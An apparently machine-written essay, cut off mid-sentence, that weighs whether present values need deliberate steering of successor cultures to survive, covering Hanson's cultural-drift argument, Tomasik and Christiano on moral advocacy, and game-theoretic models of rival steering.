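# Must we choose our cultural successors for our values to survive?

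## The question and the terms it needs

Cultural succession is the process by which one culture takes over another's influence. It has happened many times, through conquest, conversion and differences in birth rates. Philosophers, economists and others who think about the far future disagree about whether people today must choose, or at least shape, the cultures that come next for the values they care about to last.

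A schoolteacher who values open inquiry and equality between men and women might come across the economist Robin Hanson's forecast in *Four Culture Fixes* (2026). Hanson expects the population of today's dominant world civilisation to shrink, and fast-growing, insular religious groups such as the Amish (traditionalist Protestants in North America) and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) to replace it, unless human-level AI arrives soon. He thinks the world may then lose, at least for a while, such things as democracy, gender equality, sexual freedom, due process of law and open inquiry.

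The teacher could back a different heir by helping to build a community that has many children, keeps them, and still teaches them to ask questions. Hanson lists this among his options but calls it quite hard, since only a tiny fraction of cults are ever fertile, durable and insular all at once. She could instead bargain with the likely heir, or join it. In another essay, *Cultural Rationality*, Hanson suggests that someone who expects these groups to win might try to become open to believing in their God, because merging part of a weak culture into a stronger one may be the best way to save that part.

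The teacher could also leave the matter alone. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written just after an interview with Hanson, records a first reaction of "wait that doesn't sound so bad". It notes that many of its writer's most open-minded friends are recent descendants of insular, high-fertility groups. If the aim is to protect truth-seeking through a dark age, it adds, people have usually built monasteries for that. Hanson may have picked the wrong groups, but the teacher would then face the same choice about other groups.

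### What would have to survive

Her answer depends on what she wants the heirs to inherit. She may want them to keep particular commitments, such as that women and men have equal standing or that parents do not hit their children. If so, a future without those commitments is a loss, however it came about. But many of them are recent. Hanson (2026), in *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, counts the norms against slavery and corporal punishment, and those in favour of democracy and a wider range of sexual preferences, among the big changes of the modern era. A European of 1700 who wanted the commitments of 1700 to last would have tried to stop most of these changes. Anyone who wants today's commitments to last has to explain why they should stop changing now.

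She might care more about the procedures a society uses to settle disputes and find its mistakes, such as free inquiry, fair trials and elections. Heirs who kept these procedures could reach conclusions she would hate and still have inherited what she wanted to pass on. Heirs could also keep a commitment but lose the procedures, as they would in a state that enforced gender equality by jailing everyone who questioned it.

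A third reading looks to the values people would endorse after reflection, with more time, more knowledge and better arguments than they have now. On this reading, much change counts as improvement, and freezing present values would be a loss. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, which discusses how people who build powerful AI should use their influence, claims that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. The weakness of this reading is that nobody can observe what people would endorse after reflection, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a culture has rejected an old value after reflection or merely forgotten it.

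Suppose that in 2300 the heirs of today's universities argue long and openly about the family, and end by giving men and women different legal duties. If the teacher cared about the commitment, she has lost what she valued. If she cared about the procedure, she has lost nothing so far. If she cared about reflection, whether she has lost anything depends on how good the argument was.

All three readings also depend on whose values are meant. "Current human values" are not one agreed set. The economist Nathan Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, describes remarkable variation in values around the world and says that much of it is genuine disagreement about right and wrong, most visibly between religions. Some moral disagreements, though, are really about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Almost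 everybody wants health, wealth and autonomy, but as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, health and wealth are useful for nearly any goal, so people's agreement on them is weak evidence that they share goals.

We also can't assume that reflection would lead everyone to the same values. In *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor sees good arguments on both sides, and asks whether a person should become less sure of her values if two-thirds of humanity still rejected them after thorough reflection. The values of the Amish and the Haredim are also present human values, as much as the teacher's are, so if these groups inherit the future, some present human values will have survived well.

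### The vocabulary of succession

In Nunn's usage, culture is socially learned information, and tradition is the passing of that information from one generation to the next. A successor culture takes over a present culture's influence by descent, conversion, conquest or replacement. This happens on a small scale when a mill town becomes a commuter suburb and, within twenty years, the newcomers' habits determine the shop hours, the school calendar and what counts as rude.

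Steering means deliberate, organised effort to change which successor cultures emerge or what they value. A hundred couples who found a school so that their faith will outlast them are steering, but a couple bringing up their own child in the faith are not. Moral advocacy means trying to shape the far future by changing a society's long-term values, for example by campaigning for people to care about animals in the hope that their descendants still will.

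A regime is the rules, institutions and balance of power in force once a successor culture has established itself. In a shared flat, the regime is the cleaning rota, the name on the lease, and who would have to move out after a quarrel. The distinction between culture and regime matters because a culture can become dominant under a regime that protects its rivals or under one that crushes them. Lock-in occurs when one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time, as when a founder writes a trust deed that no later trustee can amend.

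Cultural selection is the process by which some cultures gain members or influence and others lose them. For example, if two congregations meet on the same street and only one keeps its teenagers, that one might be the only one left forty years later. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in chapter 11 of *Recent Issues*, defined a culture as the set of practices characteristic of a group, and held that selection acts on a culture through its contribution to the group's survival. A practice is adaptive if it tends to help a culture survive and grow, but that does not make it good. A church may keep its numbers up, for instance, by forbidding its members to speak to anyone who has left.

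Cultural drift is change in a culture's norms and values that selection does not correct. A restaurant that changes its menu for the worse finds out within a month. A society whose members come to marry later and study longer may not learn for decades how this affects it, and by then the effect is hard to trace to its cause. Unlike genetic drift, cultural drift in Hanson's sense need not be random. For *Staying Like Foragers*, he had three language models list a hundred changes in Western culture for each of several periods and score each change as a move towards the ways of foragers or those of farmers. Of the changes from the last century that the models could classify, 89% went towards the foragers. This is weak evidence about history, since the models chose the examples as well as scoring them, but it illustrates how change can run steadily in one direction and still be drift, if selection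 would not correct an unhealthy direction.

Values reach new people by three routes. In *What Explains Cultural Transmission across Generations?*, the political scientist Volha Charnysh describes how studies of cultural persistence look at all three. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, as when a girl says grace before meals because her mother does. Oblique transmission comes from other elders and from institutions, as in university teaching. In *Reproducing civilization*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2026) half-seriously describes the mission of his own teaching as "reproducing the foundations of Western civilization, one lecture at a time". Horizontal transmission passes between peers, as when a boy takes his views on dating from his classmates.

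Retention, the share of children raised in a group who stay in it as adults, matters because the routes can offset each other. A group whose couples have six children, half of whom leave, grows no faster than a group whose couples have three children who all stay.

### From moral advocacy to cultural drift

The present dispute has two sources. One is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (6 April 2013), Brian Tomasik asked what somebody with unusual values should do about the far future. His example was a person who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people regard utilitronium as boring and pointless.

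Let P be the chance that humans survive and colonise space, N the number of people competing to decide what happens then, and U the number of them who want utilitronium. If someone who wants utilitronium works against extinction and improves the odds of survival by X per cent, the expected gain, by that person's own values, is X% · P · U/N. If the same effort instead raises the number of supporters by Y per cent through persuasion, the gain is Y% · P · U/N. The better choice therefore depends only on whether X or Y is larger. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to cut extinction risk by 0.1%, whereas the same money might plausibly win 1%, 5% or 10% more supporters for a rare view. He called such numbers hand-wavy. One of his footnotes matters more than the formula for the question of succession, because in it he conceded that the relevant U/N is the share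 of supporters in the far future, which may fall back after the campaign ends.

Ten weeks later, Paul Christiano (2013) replied in *Against moral advocacy* that changing long-term social values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Tomasik resisted at first, but in a note at the top of his essay he now withdraws it to the extent that it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas, where each party gains by pushing its own interest but all end up worse off when everyone does so. He still defends spreading values by using arguments and thought experiments to help people find out what they really care about.

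The discussion continued in the same circles. Michael Dickens (2015), in *On values spreading*, wrote that extinction is a fairly clear problem and that spreading values is a less clear one. Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, drew a distinction similar to Tomasik's between the part of advocacy that prompts reflection and the part that only promotes one's own side. He concluded with mild optimism about moral advocacy overall.

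The other root is Hanson's writing on cultural drift, which reached a wider public in 2024 through an essay, *Beware Cultural Drift*, and an interview about it on The Jim Rutt Show, published as *Transcript of EP 235*. He claims that selection among whole cultures has become too weak to correct their mistakes. The argument puzzled some listeners. One of them wrote up a talk from the same year in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, following the reasoning step by step but getting lost at the point where drift becomes a problem. By 2026 Hanson was also writing about remedies, and on 26 October his blog carried a post on earlier thinkers about "deliberate culture".

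The two lines of thought differ over what makes values last. Tomasik thought it very likely that entropy or Darwinian forces would wipe out today's values, but hoped that some future power, or separate regions of space that nobody else could take over, might lock values in. Hanson puts his hope in fitness instead. He argues in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026) that "Only adaptive cultures last," so people who love a feature of the present must mix it into a culture that can survive.

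### What "requires" asks

To say that our values need steering to survive is to claim both that they would disappear without it and that it would save them. Let p₀ be the chance that they last without steering and p₁ the chance that they last with it. Steering is required in the full sense only if p₀ is close to zero and p₁ is well above it. Steering is unnecessary if both are high and futile if both are low. If p₁ is lower than p₀, steering makes the values less likely to last. A rise from 40% to 50% would make steering useful but not required, and people would then have to weigh the gain against the drawbacks.

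Both numbers depend on the values in question. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* questions Hanson's prediction that people in a poorer, less inventive future will discard truth-seeking, arguing that it is too useful to throw away. If that is right, p₀ is fairly high for at least some kinds of inquiry. Usefulness may not protect gender equality in the same way.

Whether steering is permissible or wise is a separate question. A government could try to save open inquiry by taking children from insular communities and sending them to state boarding schools. Even if that worked, most people who value open inquiry would refuse to do it.

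The three main answers disagree about these claims. People who would back a successor culture that shares their values accept both halves of the requirement, or at least think that p₀ is low and the gap is worth making sacrifices for. Hanson belongs in this group, with a qualification. He compares world culture to a ship heading for an iceberg and the growing religious groups to lifeboats, and he allows that people who like what those groups stand for, and can join or influence them, may simply do so.

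Critics of coordinated steering can agree that the values are in danger, but they deny that organised steering would save them, because rivals would respond with steering of their own and the struggle would damage whatever order resulted. Bargaining appeals to people who reason this way. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik suggests that moral tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance might make bargaining easier.

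Those who would let values compete mostly deny the first half, because they expect good values to survive the competition. In a comment on Bryan Caplan's *Hanson-Caplan*, a conversation about culture between the two economists, one reader said Caplan seemed to assume that "W.E.I.R.D." culture (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) is winning because it is better. The reader noted that this contradicts Hanson's forecast that insular religious groups will replace it. Others in this camp would add that a value that loses a fair contest was not worth saving. That is a judgement about what counts as a loss, and someone could hold it even if all of Hanson's forecasts came true.

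## The case for backing successor cultures that share our values

Hanson's case for acting depends on a difference between changes that people can make on their own and changes that a whole society has to make together. A cook can change a recipe on her own, but she can't sell a kidney, because the law forbids it almost everywhere. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, the interview that prompted *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson names Iran as the one exception. If paid donation goes well there, other countries may copy it, but until they do, people outside Iran can't test it themselves.

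Hanson compares shared rules of this sort to the features that define a species. Members of a species must share the same basic structure to breed, so that structure can't evolve through competition among them. It changes when some species leave many descendant species and others die out. Hanson thinks selection among species has mattered more than selection within them, because more of today's life descends from reefs, rivers and rainforests, which hold many small species, than from large open habitats. He called the effect substantial but said he would have to check the papers for its size. He sees the same pattern in business. A good idea spreads faster within a large firm than between firms, but he reports that industries with many small firms innovate more overall.

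### How cultural evolution might break

We can picture each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures grow and split inside one region of this space and shrink outside it. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the points drift as cultures change their habits. Some points will stay inside the region if there are many of them, if leaving it brings quick and heavy penalties, and if neither the region nor the points move fast. Hanson thinks all these conditions held for most of the world in 1700 and have all become much less favorable since.

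| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of roughly a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, under a single elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine or disease could finish off a village with bad habits | Wealth, health and peace protect nearly everyone; birth rates still select, but slowly |
| Change in surroundings | World economy doubles in about 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
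| Change in norms | People try to live as their parents did | Activists and youth movements try to change how people live |

Nation states caused much of the loss of cultural variety. In the late nineteenth century, France imposed a common language, common measures and a single market on its villages. Over the last century, the world's elites also grew alike. Hanson allows that, counted differently, there might be ten large cultures today instead of one, which would still be very few. He dates the change in norms to around 1900, when modernists began to seek new ways of living and high schools brought teenagers together. In surveys he has run, the young win at least three-quarters of the conflicts between young and old. His only objection to youth movements is that they don't choose their causes by asking what would help their society last.

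Hanson expects the population to shrink first, then the economy. Innovation would then slow, since he thinks it has so far been roughly proportional to economic activity. Liberal institutions would be lost next. He thinks other countries adopted them largely because liberal countries were winning, and that this motive fades when there is little innovation left to gain. Eventually another civilisation would take over. Besides democracy and open inquiry, *Four Culture Fixes* lists pacifism and modern artistic genres among the things at risk.

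Storing a culture's treasures might not save them. If a foundation scattered memory sticks holding the Library of Congress around the world, Hanson imagines that new rulers would hunt down the sticks and warn their children that such objects were satanic. He argues that the knowledge that survived the fall of Rome was useful on a small scale and didn't offend the dominant religion. By those criteria, a drainage manual would be much more likely to survive than a habit of questioning scripture.

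*Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls the step from fewer people to less innovation the weakest in the argument. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think formal education and research institutions have made progress less sensitive to population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, but this doesn't address the point about institutions. Hanson grants that machines could do the work of the missing people, but doubts that they will become cheap and capable enough in time. His interviewer finds that doubt pessimistic, given recent progress.

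Other critics say that selection now acts on new units. Firms compete for profit, religions for members and cities for residents, while governments copy policies that seem to work elsewhere. El Salvador doesn't have to conquer other Latin American countries for their politicians to study its crackdown on gangs. If selection now works this way, a bad practice can disappear while its followers survive, and much faster than a starving village did.

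Hanson replies that his theory predicts this. A few large cultures should be very good at improving whatever individuals and firms are free to vary. He sees the danger in norms that everybody shares, such as how much attention parents owe each child, or how settled a couple should be before having one. A couple who defy such norms gain little, and no firm can make money by getting them right. This answer works better for competition between firms than for copying between countries, since countries do copy each other's laws, as Hanson concedes in his remark about Iran. He would have to show that they copy the wrong things. Persistently low birth rates in rich countries are some evidence of that, though only for one set of norms.

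*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom cultural drift is a problem, since selection would be working as it does in any healthy system if the Amish replaced liberal society. Hanson replied under the post that we value things about our culture that its replacement would destroy, and that Romans who liked their own culture should have tried to prevent its fall. That is a fair answer, but it means that the theory of selection provides only a forecast. The reason to act on that forecast comes from attachment to particular values, not from the theory.

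### Founding an heir

The most direct remedy is to start a new culture that has many children, keeps them for generations and carries more of what we value. Hanson has known many unconventional groups and says few stay unconventional in the same way for long. They take up a new enthusiasm every decade or so, and their children go to college and become unconventional in some other way. The Amish avoid this by giving up technology that would make it easier to mix with outsiders. A horse and buggy limits how far a family can travel to meet other people, and Hanson thinks that is its purpose.

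Zuzalu shows how easily a softer attempt to found a culture can fade. In 2023 it brought together about 200 people from the cryptocurrency, longevity, rationalist and AI communities for two months. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in a passage Hanson quotes in *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix* that plans for new forms of governance and legal autonomy fell away, and later gatherings became shorter, smaller and more generic. Buterin now favours permanent sites but fears that they will turn into glorified coworking spaces. A two-month stay is a weak test of whether anyone can found a culture, since nobody there had to bring up a child in it. But Zuzalu does illustrate Hanson's complaint that new communities seldom differ from their surroundings on marriage, children or anything else that would affect whether they last.

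Hanson has no method with a better success rate than past attempts, so he suggests making more of them, perhaps ten or a hundred times as many. Society could fund groups that are close to becoming full cults but lack money. Suppose, for illustration, that one cult in a thousand turns out fertile, durable and insular. A hundred new cults would then give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would give about 63%. If only one in ten of those lasting groups also taught its children to question things, getting at least one that did would take ten times as many attempts for the same odds.

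The true odds may well be worse, because the requirements conflict. A group keeps its children as members partly by limiting what they hear from outsiders, and open inquiry requires listening to outsiders. When the interviewer asked Hanson whether cultural variety and open inquiry conflict, he said this was not clear and turned to the solution he prefers, which is to let a better form of government handle the problem. For the teacher in the first section, this conflict is the hardest part of founding a successor culture. Her school would have to encourage pupils to doubt everything, and most of them would still have to keep the faith and raise six children in it.

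In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson expects the few successor cultures that succeed to be religious, because the strongest cultural divides today run along religious lines. He also expects their success to be temporary. They would grow rich, trade more widely, come to resemble each other and begin to drift too. He thinks AI successors could do the same.

Perhaps nobody needs to found a new culture, because people have always left insular groups. The interviewer pointed to Israel, where people move from strict orthodoxy towards secular life, and to his own friends in San Francisco and New York, who have few children but whose parents or grandparents came from large families. He saw no reason why fertile communities couldn't keep supplying liberal cities with people indefinitely. Hanson answered that people who leave such groups join the liberal world because it is large and attractive. Once it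 has shrunk, he argued, someone who leaves the Amish will become a laxer sort of Amish, with no particular reason to take up science or democracy. Who is right depends on how big a liberal society must be to keep attracting people, and neither man gave a figure.

### Repairing the culture we have

Hanson's other remedies would reform our present culture rather than start new ones. One would give capitalism control of more of life, because firms whose cultures go bad still go bankrupt and are replaced by new firms. For-profit governments would look for regulations to cut. Investors would pay parents to have children who would later earn them a return. In the interview he extends this to for-profit orphanages that would raise children and sell them at eighteen, though he notes that the law against slavery forbids it. He also wants to let foundations reinvest all their earnings for as long as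 they like, until their savings push interest rates down to the economy's growth rate. At 5% interest, £100 due in a century is worth about 76p today, but at 1% it is worth about £37. Lower rates would therefore give investors a reason to care whether civilisation lasts long enough for them to be paid.

He calls another remedy "adaption policy". A group would commit to measuring, a century or two from now, how much influence it had passed on through its descendants and ideas. Betting markets would estimate the result in advance, and the group would reward or punish its leaders as the price rose or fell. Small groups could try this, but their members would have to overcome the taboo on "Social Darwinism", the label for past attempts to run society by the survival of the fittest.

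Few people feel much passion for being adaptive, so Hanson also proposes what he calls sacred policy. A large group would adopt a goal that it could treat as sacred and that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space or an end to ageing. People drop ordinary goals when they become demanding, but they are ashamed to drop sacred ones. Hanson hopes that they would make sacrifices for space settlement that they would never make to prevent cultural drift.

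For *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson asked poll respondents where they would start. About 31% would hand the problem to a more competent form of governance, 28% would try to reverse particular trends, and 20% would repair the conditions for cultural evolution. The remaining 21% chose none of these or thought the problem not worth solving. Asked about eight ways to repair the conditions, respondents ranked more capitalism and a world split into insular cultures highest. They ranked AI competing at subsistence wages lowest, which surprised Hanson because people often tell him that AI will fix everything. They liked the idea of bringing back norms from before 1700, and of treating cultural activists as villains, but thought both would be extremely hard to achieve. Polls like these show what appeals to people who answer Hanson's questions, but they are weak evidence of which remedy would work.

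### Joining an heir

Someone who can neither found a culture nor repair one could still join the likely winner. *Cultural Rationality* begins with conquered peoples, who often adopt the conqueror's language and gods. Hanson thinks this makes sense, since victory is evidence that the conqueror's ways work. He argues that if you can already foresee who will be dominant in three centuries, you needn't wait to be conquered before adopting their ways. The Amish and Haredim have stayed insular through a century of upheaval. The leaders of the wider culture, meanwhile, have less power over it than chief executives have over their firms, and chief executives regularly fail to stop their firms' cultures from decaying.

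Hanson thinks people are right to resist conquerors while they have a decent chance of winning, because regaining a whole culture is better than having a little influence on someone else's. When the chance gets too small, he recommends "abject submission". His advice therefore depends heavily on confidence in a forecast spanning centuries. Someone who gave liberal society even a one-in-three chance of recovering might do better to stay and help it.

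Hanson agrees that people can't simply decide to believe in a God because it would be useful, but he says they can choose their company, reading and habits, which change what they believe. He also thinks that a culture's success is some evidence for its beliefs, because cultures that believe more true things should on average do better. He admits that this evidence is weak, but says it can be enough to act on if you care enough about being adaptive. It can't settle much about doctrine, though, since the Amish and the Haredim have both flourished while disagreeing about whether Jesus was the Messiah.

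The strongest objection concerns what a convert should copy. There is no particular evidence that religion explains these groups' growth. Hanson replies that we seldom know which features make a culture succeed, which is why people evolved to copy the whole package. But the teacher wants to join to change the culture by adding open inquiry or equality for women. If nobody knows which features matter, she can't know that her additions are harmless, and the elders have good reason to refuse them. Hanson also warns that existing members may not accept newcomers.

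A reader of the essay suggested a gentler option, Catholics who accept everything their Church teaches. He says they have large families, raise their children in contact with the wider culture and include many scientists, doctors and software developers, though this is one believer's account of people he knows. Someone who founds a new culture can decide what it teaches, but it will probably not last. A convert to the Amish joins a culture more likely to last but has almost no say in what it teaches. A sensible choice, as the reader's example suggests, is a group that is already growing and already values some science, because a convert would have less to change.

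### Steering towards what?

Hanson's proposals have gradually converged on deliberate steering, in which people would choose their norms instead of relying on accident and selection to sort good ones from bad. They would have to learn how to manage a culture, build governments capable of it, and care more about whether their culture is adaptive, none of which he calls easy.

Hanson's favourite version, in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, uses futarchy, a form of government he devised in which the public chooses how to measure success and betting markets pick the policies expected to improve that measure. A large polity might give a sacred long-term goal 30% of the weight in its measure and divide the rest among ordinary aims such as peace, income, respect and leisure. Hanson would have companies practise first. Traders would bet on how a firm's policies affect its culture and how its culture affects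 its share price, and each trader could concentrate on the link they understood.

Companies need practice at changing their cultures. Hanson reports that big programmes to change a corporate culture fail two-thirds of the time, and that firms last less than twenty years in the S&P 500 share index, mostly because their cultures go bad. A reader suggested instead that firms usually enter the index after a run of luck, and drop out when it ends. The failure rate is also evidence against trying to steer cultures, because if executives with great power and strong incentives usually can't redirect a few thousand employees, a government will struggle to redirect a civilisation. Hanson takes this difficulty as a reason to start experiments early.

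Keeping our values is a different goal from making a culture adaptive. Our values survive if people in 2300 still hold fair trials and treat women as equals, whereas a culture is adaptive if its members have many descendants and a lot of influence, whatever they believe. Hanson wants both, and the same policy would often serve both, since a culture that dies out can't keep anyone's values. But suppose prediction markets indicated that giving girls less schooling would do more than anything else to prevent a collapse. A government trying to keep our values would refuse to do this, even though a government concerned only with adaptiveness would adopt the policy.

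This worry is more than hypothetical, because Hanson is suspicious of some of the things he treasures. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists 32 modern trends that might be maladaptive, including democracy, pacifism, sexual tolerance, the fight against sexism, the wider sharing of information and the abolition of slavery. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson describes the intellectual world he has loved all his life, where clever young people discuss big problems in the abstract and then change policy and culture. He now thinks such circles contribute to the decline, because they overturn norms without regard to adaptiveness and over-regulate. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also points out a circularity, since we want to protect sacred things from natural selection, but the wish to resist it is supposed to be what is killing us.

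Hanson proposes bundling the features we love with adaptive ones. Whether the bundle lasts depends on how much each feature slows a culture's growth. Fair courts may not slow it at all, since people trade more readily where judges are honest. A style of music has almost no effect on growth, so it can easily be included. Other features do slow growth. Imagine two groups of equal size that are alike except that one keeps a treasured custom and grows 5% less in each generation as a result. After ten generations, or about 250 years, the group with the custom still makes up 37% of the total. After fifty generations, it makes up 7%. Bundling can therefore preserve a value that slightly slows growth through the next few centuries, which is most of what Hanson is worried about, but it can't keep that value common for good while rivals are free to drop it. The calculation also assumes that nobody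 in the group with the custom notices the other group's advantage and abandons it.

Hanson doesn't claim that the bundle is secure. He isn't convinced that capitalism would have much use for abstract inquiry. A futarchy could make inquiry an official goal, but he is wary of that because each extra goal makes collapse harder to prevent and agreement harder to reach. He would rather bet that the easiest way to save the present civilisation will leave inquiry alone, and he thinks inquiry has a better chance there than among the Amish or Haredim. That bet seems reasonable for inquiry but riskier for gender equality, because a government that wanted more births would be tempted to interfere with how women study, work and marry. Hanson's advice to pick the few things you care about most therefore makes sense, though it means giving up on the rest.

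### The altruistic case for spreading values

A person can want to shape the values of the future without expecting any decline. In an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik assumed that humanity may well spread through space, and asked whose values would guide it. The first section covered his comparison between preventing extinction and winning supporters, and his later retreat from its more combative uses. He didn't think we could count on people discovering the right values for themselves as they become more intelligent. Anything that wants to survive has to learn how the world works, but he saw no comparable pressure on it to share his values.

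Another objection was that if everybody promoted their own values, nobody would guard against extinction. He answered that most people will go on guarding against it because they care about themselves, their grandchildren and their society. Unusual values lack this self-interested support, so an extra campaigner makes more difference to them.

Tomasik's basic formula assigns no value to a future without utilitronium. He then gives such a future a value E, on a scale where a future full of utilitronium is worth 1, so preventing extinction has some value even if the future contains no utilitronium. For a rare view, the value of preventing extinction divided by the value of persuasion becomes (X/Y) · [1 + E ÷ (U/N)]. If one person in 100,000 supports the view and E is 1/10,000, the term in brackets equals 11. Tomasik still prefers persuasion, because he thinks X/Y could be a thousandth or less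 when so few people hold the view.

The calculation comes out differently for the teacher. Suppose that half of the people who will decide the future already support gender equality, and that she thinks a future without it would be half as good as one with it. If humanity survives, she can expect a future worth 0.75, so improving the odds of survival by X% gains 0.75 · X% · P. Winning converts affects only the half of the future's value that depends on gender equality, so Y% more supporters gain 0.25 · Y% · P. To match a 0.1% improvement in the odds of survival, she would need 0.3% more supporters, which is 750,000 converts if 500 million people decide the future. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organisation might win 50,000 converts to a view that already had 50 million supporters. On these numbers, she should work on survival. The altruistic argument is strongest for values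 that few people hold and that would make an enormous difference if they prevailed.

Concern for neglected sentient beings may be a value of that kind. Some effective altruists favour "moral circle expansion", which means persuading people to give weight to the interests of beings such as farm animals and any artificial minds that can suffer. Vast numbers of such beings could exist in the far future, and those with power over them might gain nothing by treating them well. Advocates expect less resistance than missionaries meet when they ask people to change their religion, because hardly anyone takes pride in caring about few creatures.

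Supporters admit that this case rests largely on intuition, and that people's concern might shrink again after a campaign ends. Hanson's forecast would add to their difficulties, because kindness to animals can spread through universities and newspapers without leading anyone to have more children or build a more durable community. If it spreads that way, most new supporters will belong to the culture he expects to shrink. Advocates who think he may be right would also need to win over members of the growing religious groups.

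## The case that coordinated steering would undermine what it sets up

If campaigners set out to win over the Amish or the Haredim, the elders would notice. They already limit what their young people hear from outside, and an organised effort to change those young people's minds would give them a reason to limit it further. Critics of coordinated steering often begin with reactions like this, but they also have other worries. A tolerant order may lose its tolerance while its founders are setting it up. A culture that grows only because of subsidies may shrink when they end. The wrong people may take over an institution powerful enough to choose everyone's cultural successors. These arguments rest on different facts, so a plan that avoids one of these problems may still fail because of another.

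### Rivals can steer too

In Baumann's summary, Christiano's case against moral advocacy is that other groups will respond by spreading opposing values, and nothing will change overall. The case applies to campaigns on behalf of God or ancestors as much as to those for animals. The LessWrong post *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes Christiano's argument that everyone can use their resources to make the pie bigger or to take a bigger slice, and that everyone would much prefer a world in which people made it bigger.

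Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Two factions, A and B, each hold 100 units of resources, and each can spend up to 20 of them on promoting its values. Each unit spent is gone, but it adds four units to the spender's influence over what remains. If A spends a and B spends b, then 200 − a − b units remain, and A's share of them is (100 + 4a) ÷ (200 + 4a + 4b). When A spends 20 and B spends nothing, 180 units remain. A controls 180/280 of them, or 64%, which gives A about 116 units and B about 64.

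| | B holds back | B spends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 64, B gets 116 |
| A spends 20 | A gets 116, B gets 64 | A gets 80, B gets 80 |

A does better by spending whether or not B spends, getting 116 rather than 100 if B doesn't and 80 rather than 64 if B does. The same is true for B, so both spend and end up with 80 each. They would have had 100 each if neither had spent, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

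The trap exists only because promotion is so effective here. If each unit spent on promotion produced less than 1.25 units of influence instead of four, a faction would lose by spending whatever its rival did, and neither would need a treaty to stop. Counter-steering therefore becomes a more serious objection as steering becomes more effective.

The two sides can gain from a truce without liking each other. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes humans facing a machine that wants only paperclips. Neither cares what the other wants, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A secular feminist and a strictly Orthodox rabbi have far more in common than the humans and the machine do.

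But knowing that a truce would help both sides doesn't give either of them a reason to stop first. Christiano says he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even with no realistic hope that the other side would do the same in return. He asks what you would do if your opponent were a perfect copy of you, made a few seconds ago. The copy will presumably reason as you do, so you are in effect choosing between 100 each and 80 each. He then asks how long the copy would have to live separately before you felt free to cheat it. Real rivals aren't copies, but they may still make the same choice if they think alike. In the example, a faction that treats its own choice as evidence of its rival's should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 72% chance that both will choose the same way.

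Tomasik originally doubted that the link between people's choices was strong enough for this to work. He later withdrew his support for defection because he came to see more strategic value in compromise than he had before, which didn't require him to change his mind about the link. He had already suggested in his essay building institutions that would change the payoffs and make cooperation more robust. In the retraction he adds that purely self-promotional campaigns waste resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

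Christiano also gives a more practical reason for restraint. He is glad to work on a cause that most people think is good, because much of what altruists can hope to achieve depends on broad support from the rest of the world. If a group becomes known for trying to control the future's values, others may not want to help it with anything else.

Factions also meet repeatedly, as Baumann points out, which makes cooperation more attractive even to selfish ones. If the game above repeats, and a faction that breaks the truce faces a rival who spends in every later round, the faction gains 16 units once but loses 20 units in each of those later rounds. Keeping the truce is then the better choice as long as there is at least a 44% chance of another round. Lock-in would remove this protection, because a faction that expects to win permanently has no retaliation to fear. A rival who suspects this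 has a reason to spend first.

Holding back doesn't work against a rival who will spend regardless. If B is certain to spend, A gets 64 by holding back and 80 by spending. Someone who accepts Hanson's forecast sees the Amish and the Haredim as roughly like B. They have worked for generations to keep their children in their communities, and they won't stop just because liberals have decided not to found communities of their own. *Considerations for growing the pie* allows for such cases, saying that people have an obligation not to let others eat them and should probably at least respond in kind.

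Baumann argues that most advocacy is not a fight between opposing sides, because values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants total welfare to be as low as possible, for example. Many people don't share a concern for farm animals, but he knew of no movement campaigning against it. He contrasts this with the Westboro Baptist Church, whose anti-gay preaching may have created more activists for the other side. One of his readers replied that advocacy for animals still has losers, because people who come to care about animals will have less to spend on humans.

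The reader's point applies with more force to succession. A society can become kinder to animals without anyone changing religion, but a child raised as a secular liberal is not growing up Haredi. If a steering campaign takes children or converts from a group, that group will see it as an attack. A new community that grows by having its own children will probably provoke much less opposition, at least until it is large enough to swing elections.

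### Founding tolerance by intolerant means

Steering could also go wrong with no rivals left. If the teacher's allies won, they might try to establish open inquiry by closing religious schools, promoting people with the right opinions and making children memorize slogans about open-mindedness. The next generation might then recite the case for inquiry perfectly without ever having practiced it.

C. S. Lewis had a similar fear in *The Abolition of Man*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Lewis pictures an age that can give its descendants whatever values it pleases. He calls the few people who would choose those values "conditioners". He thinks everyone born later would be weaker, because the conditioners would have decided in advance how those people would use even their most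 wonderful machines.

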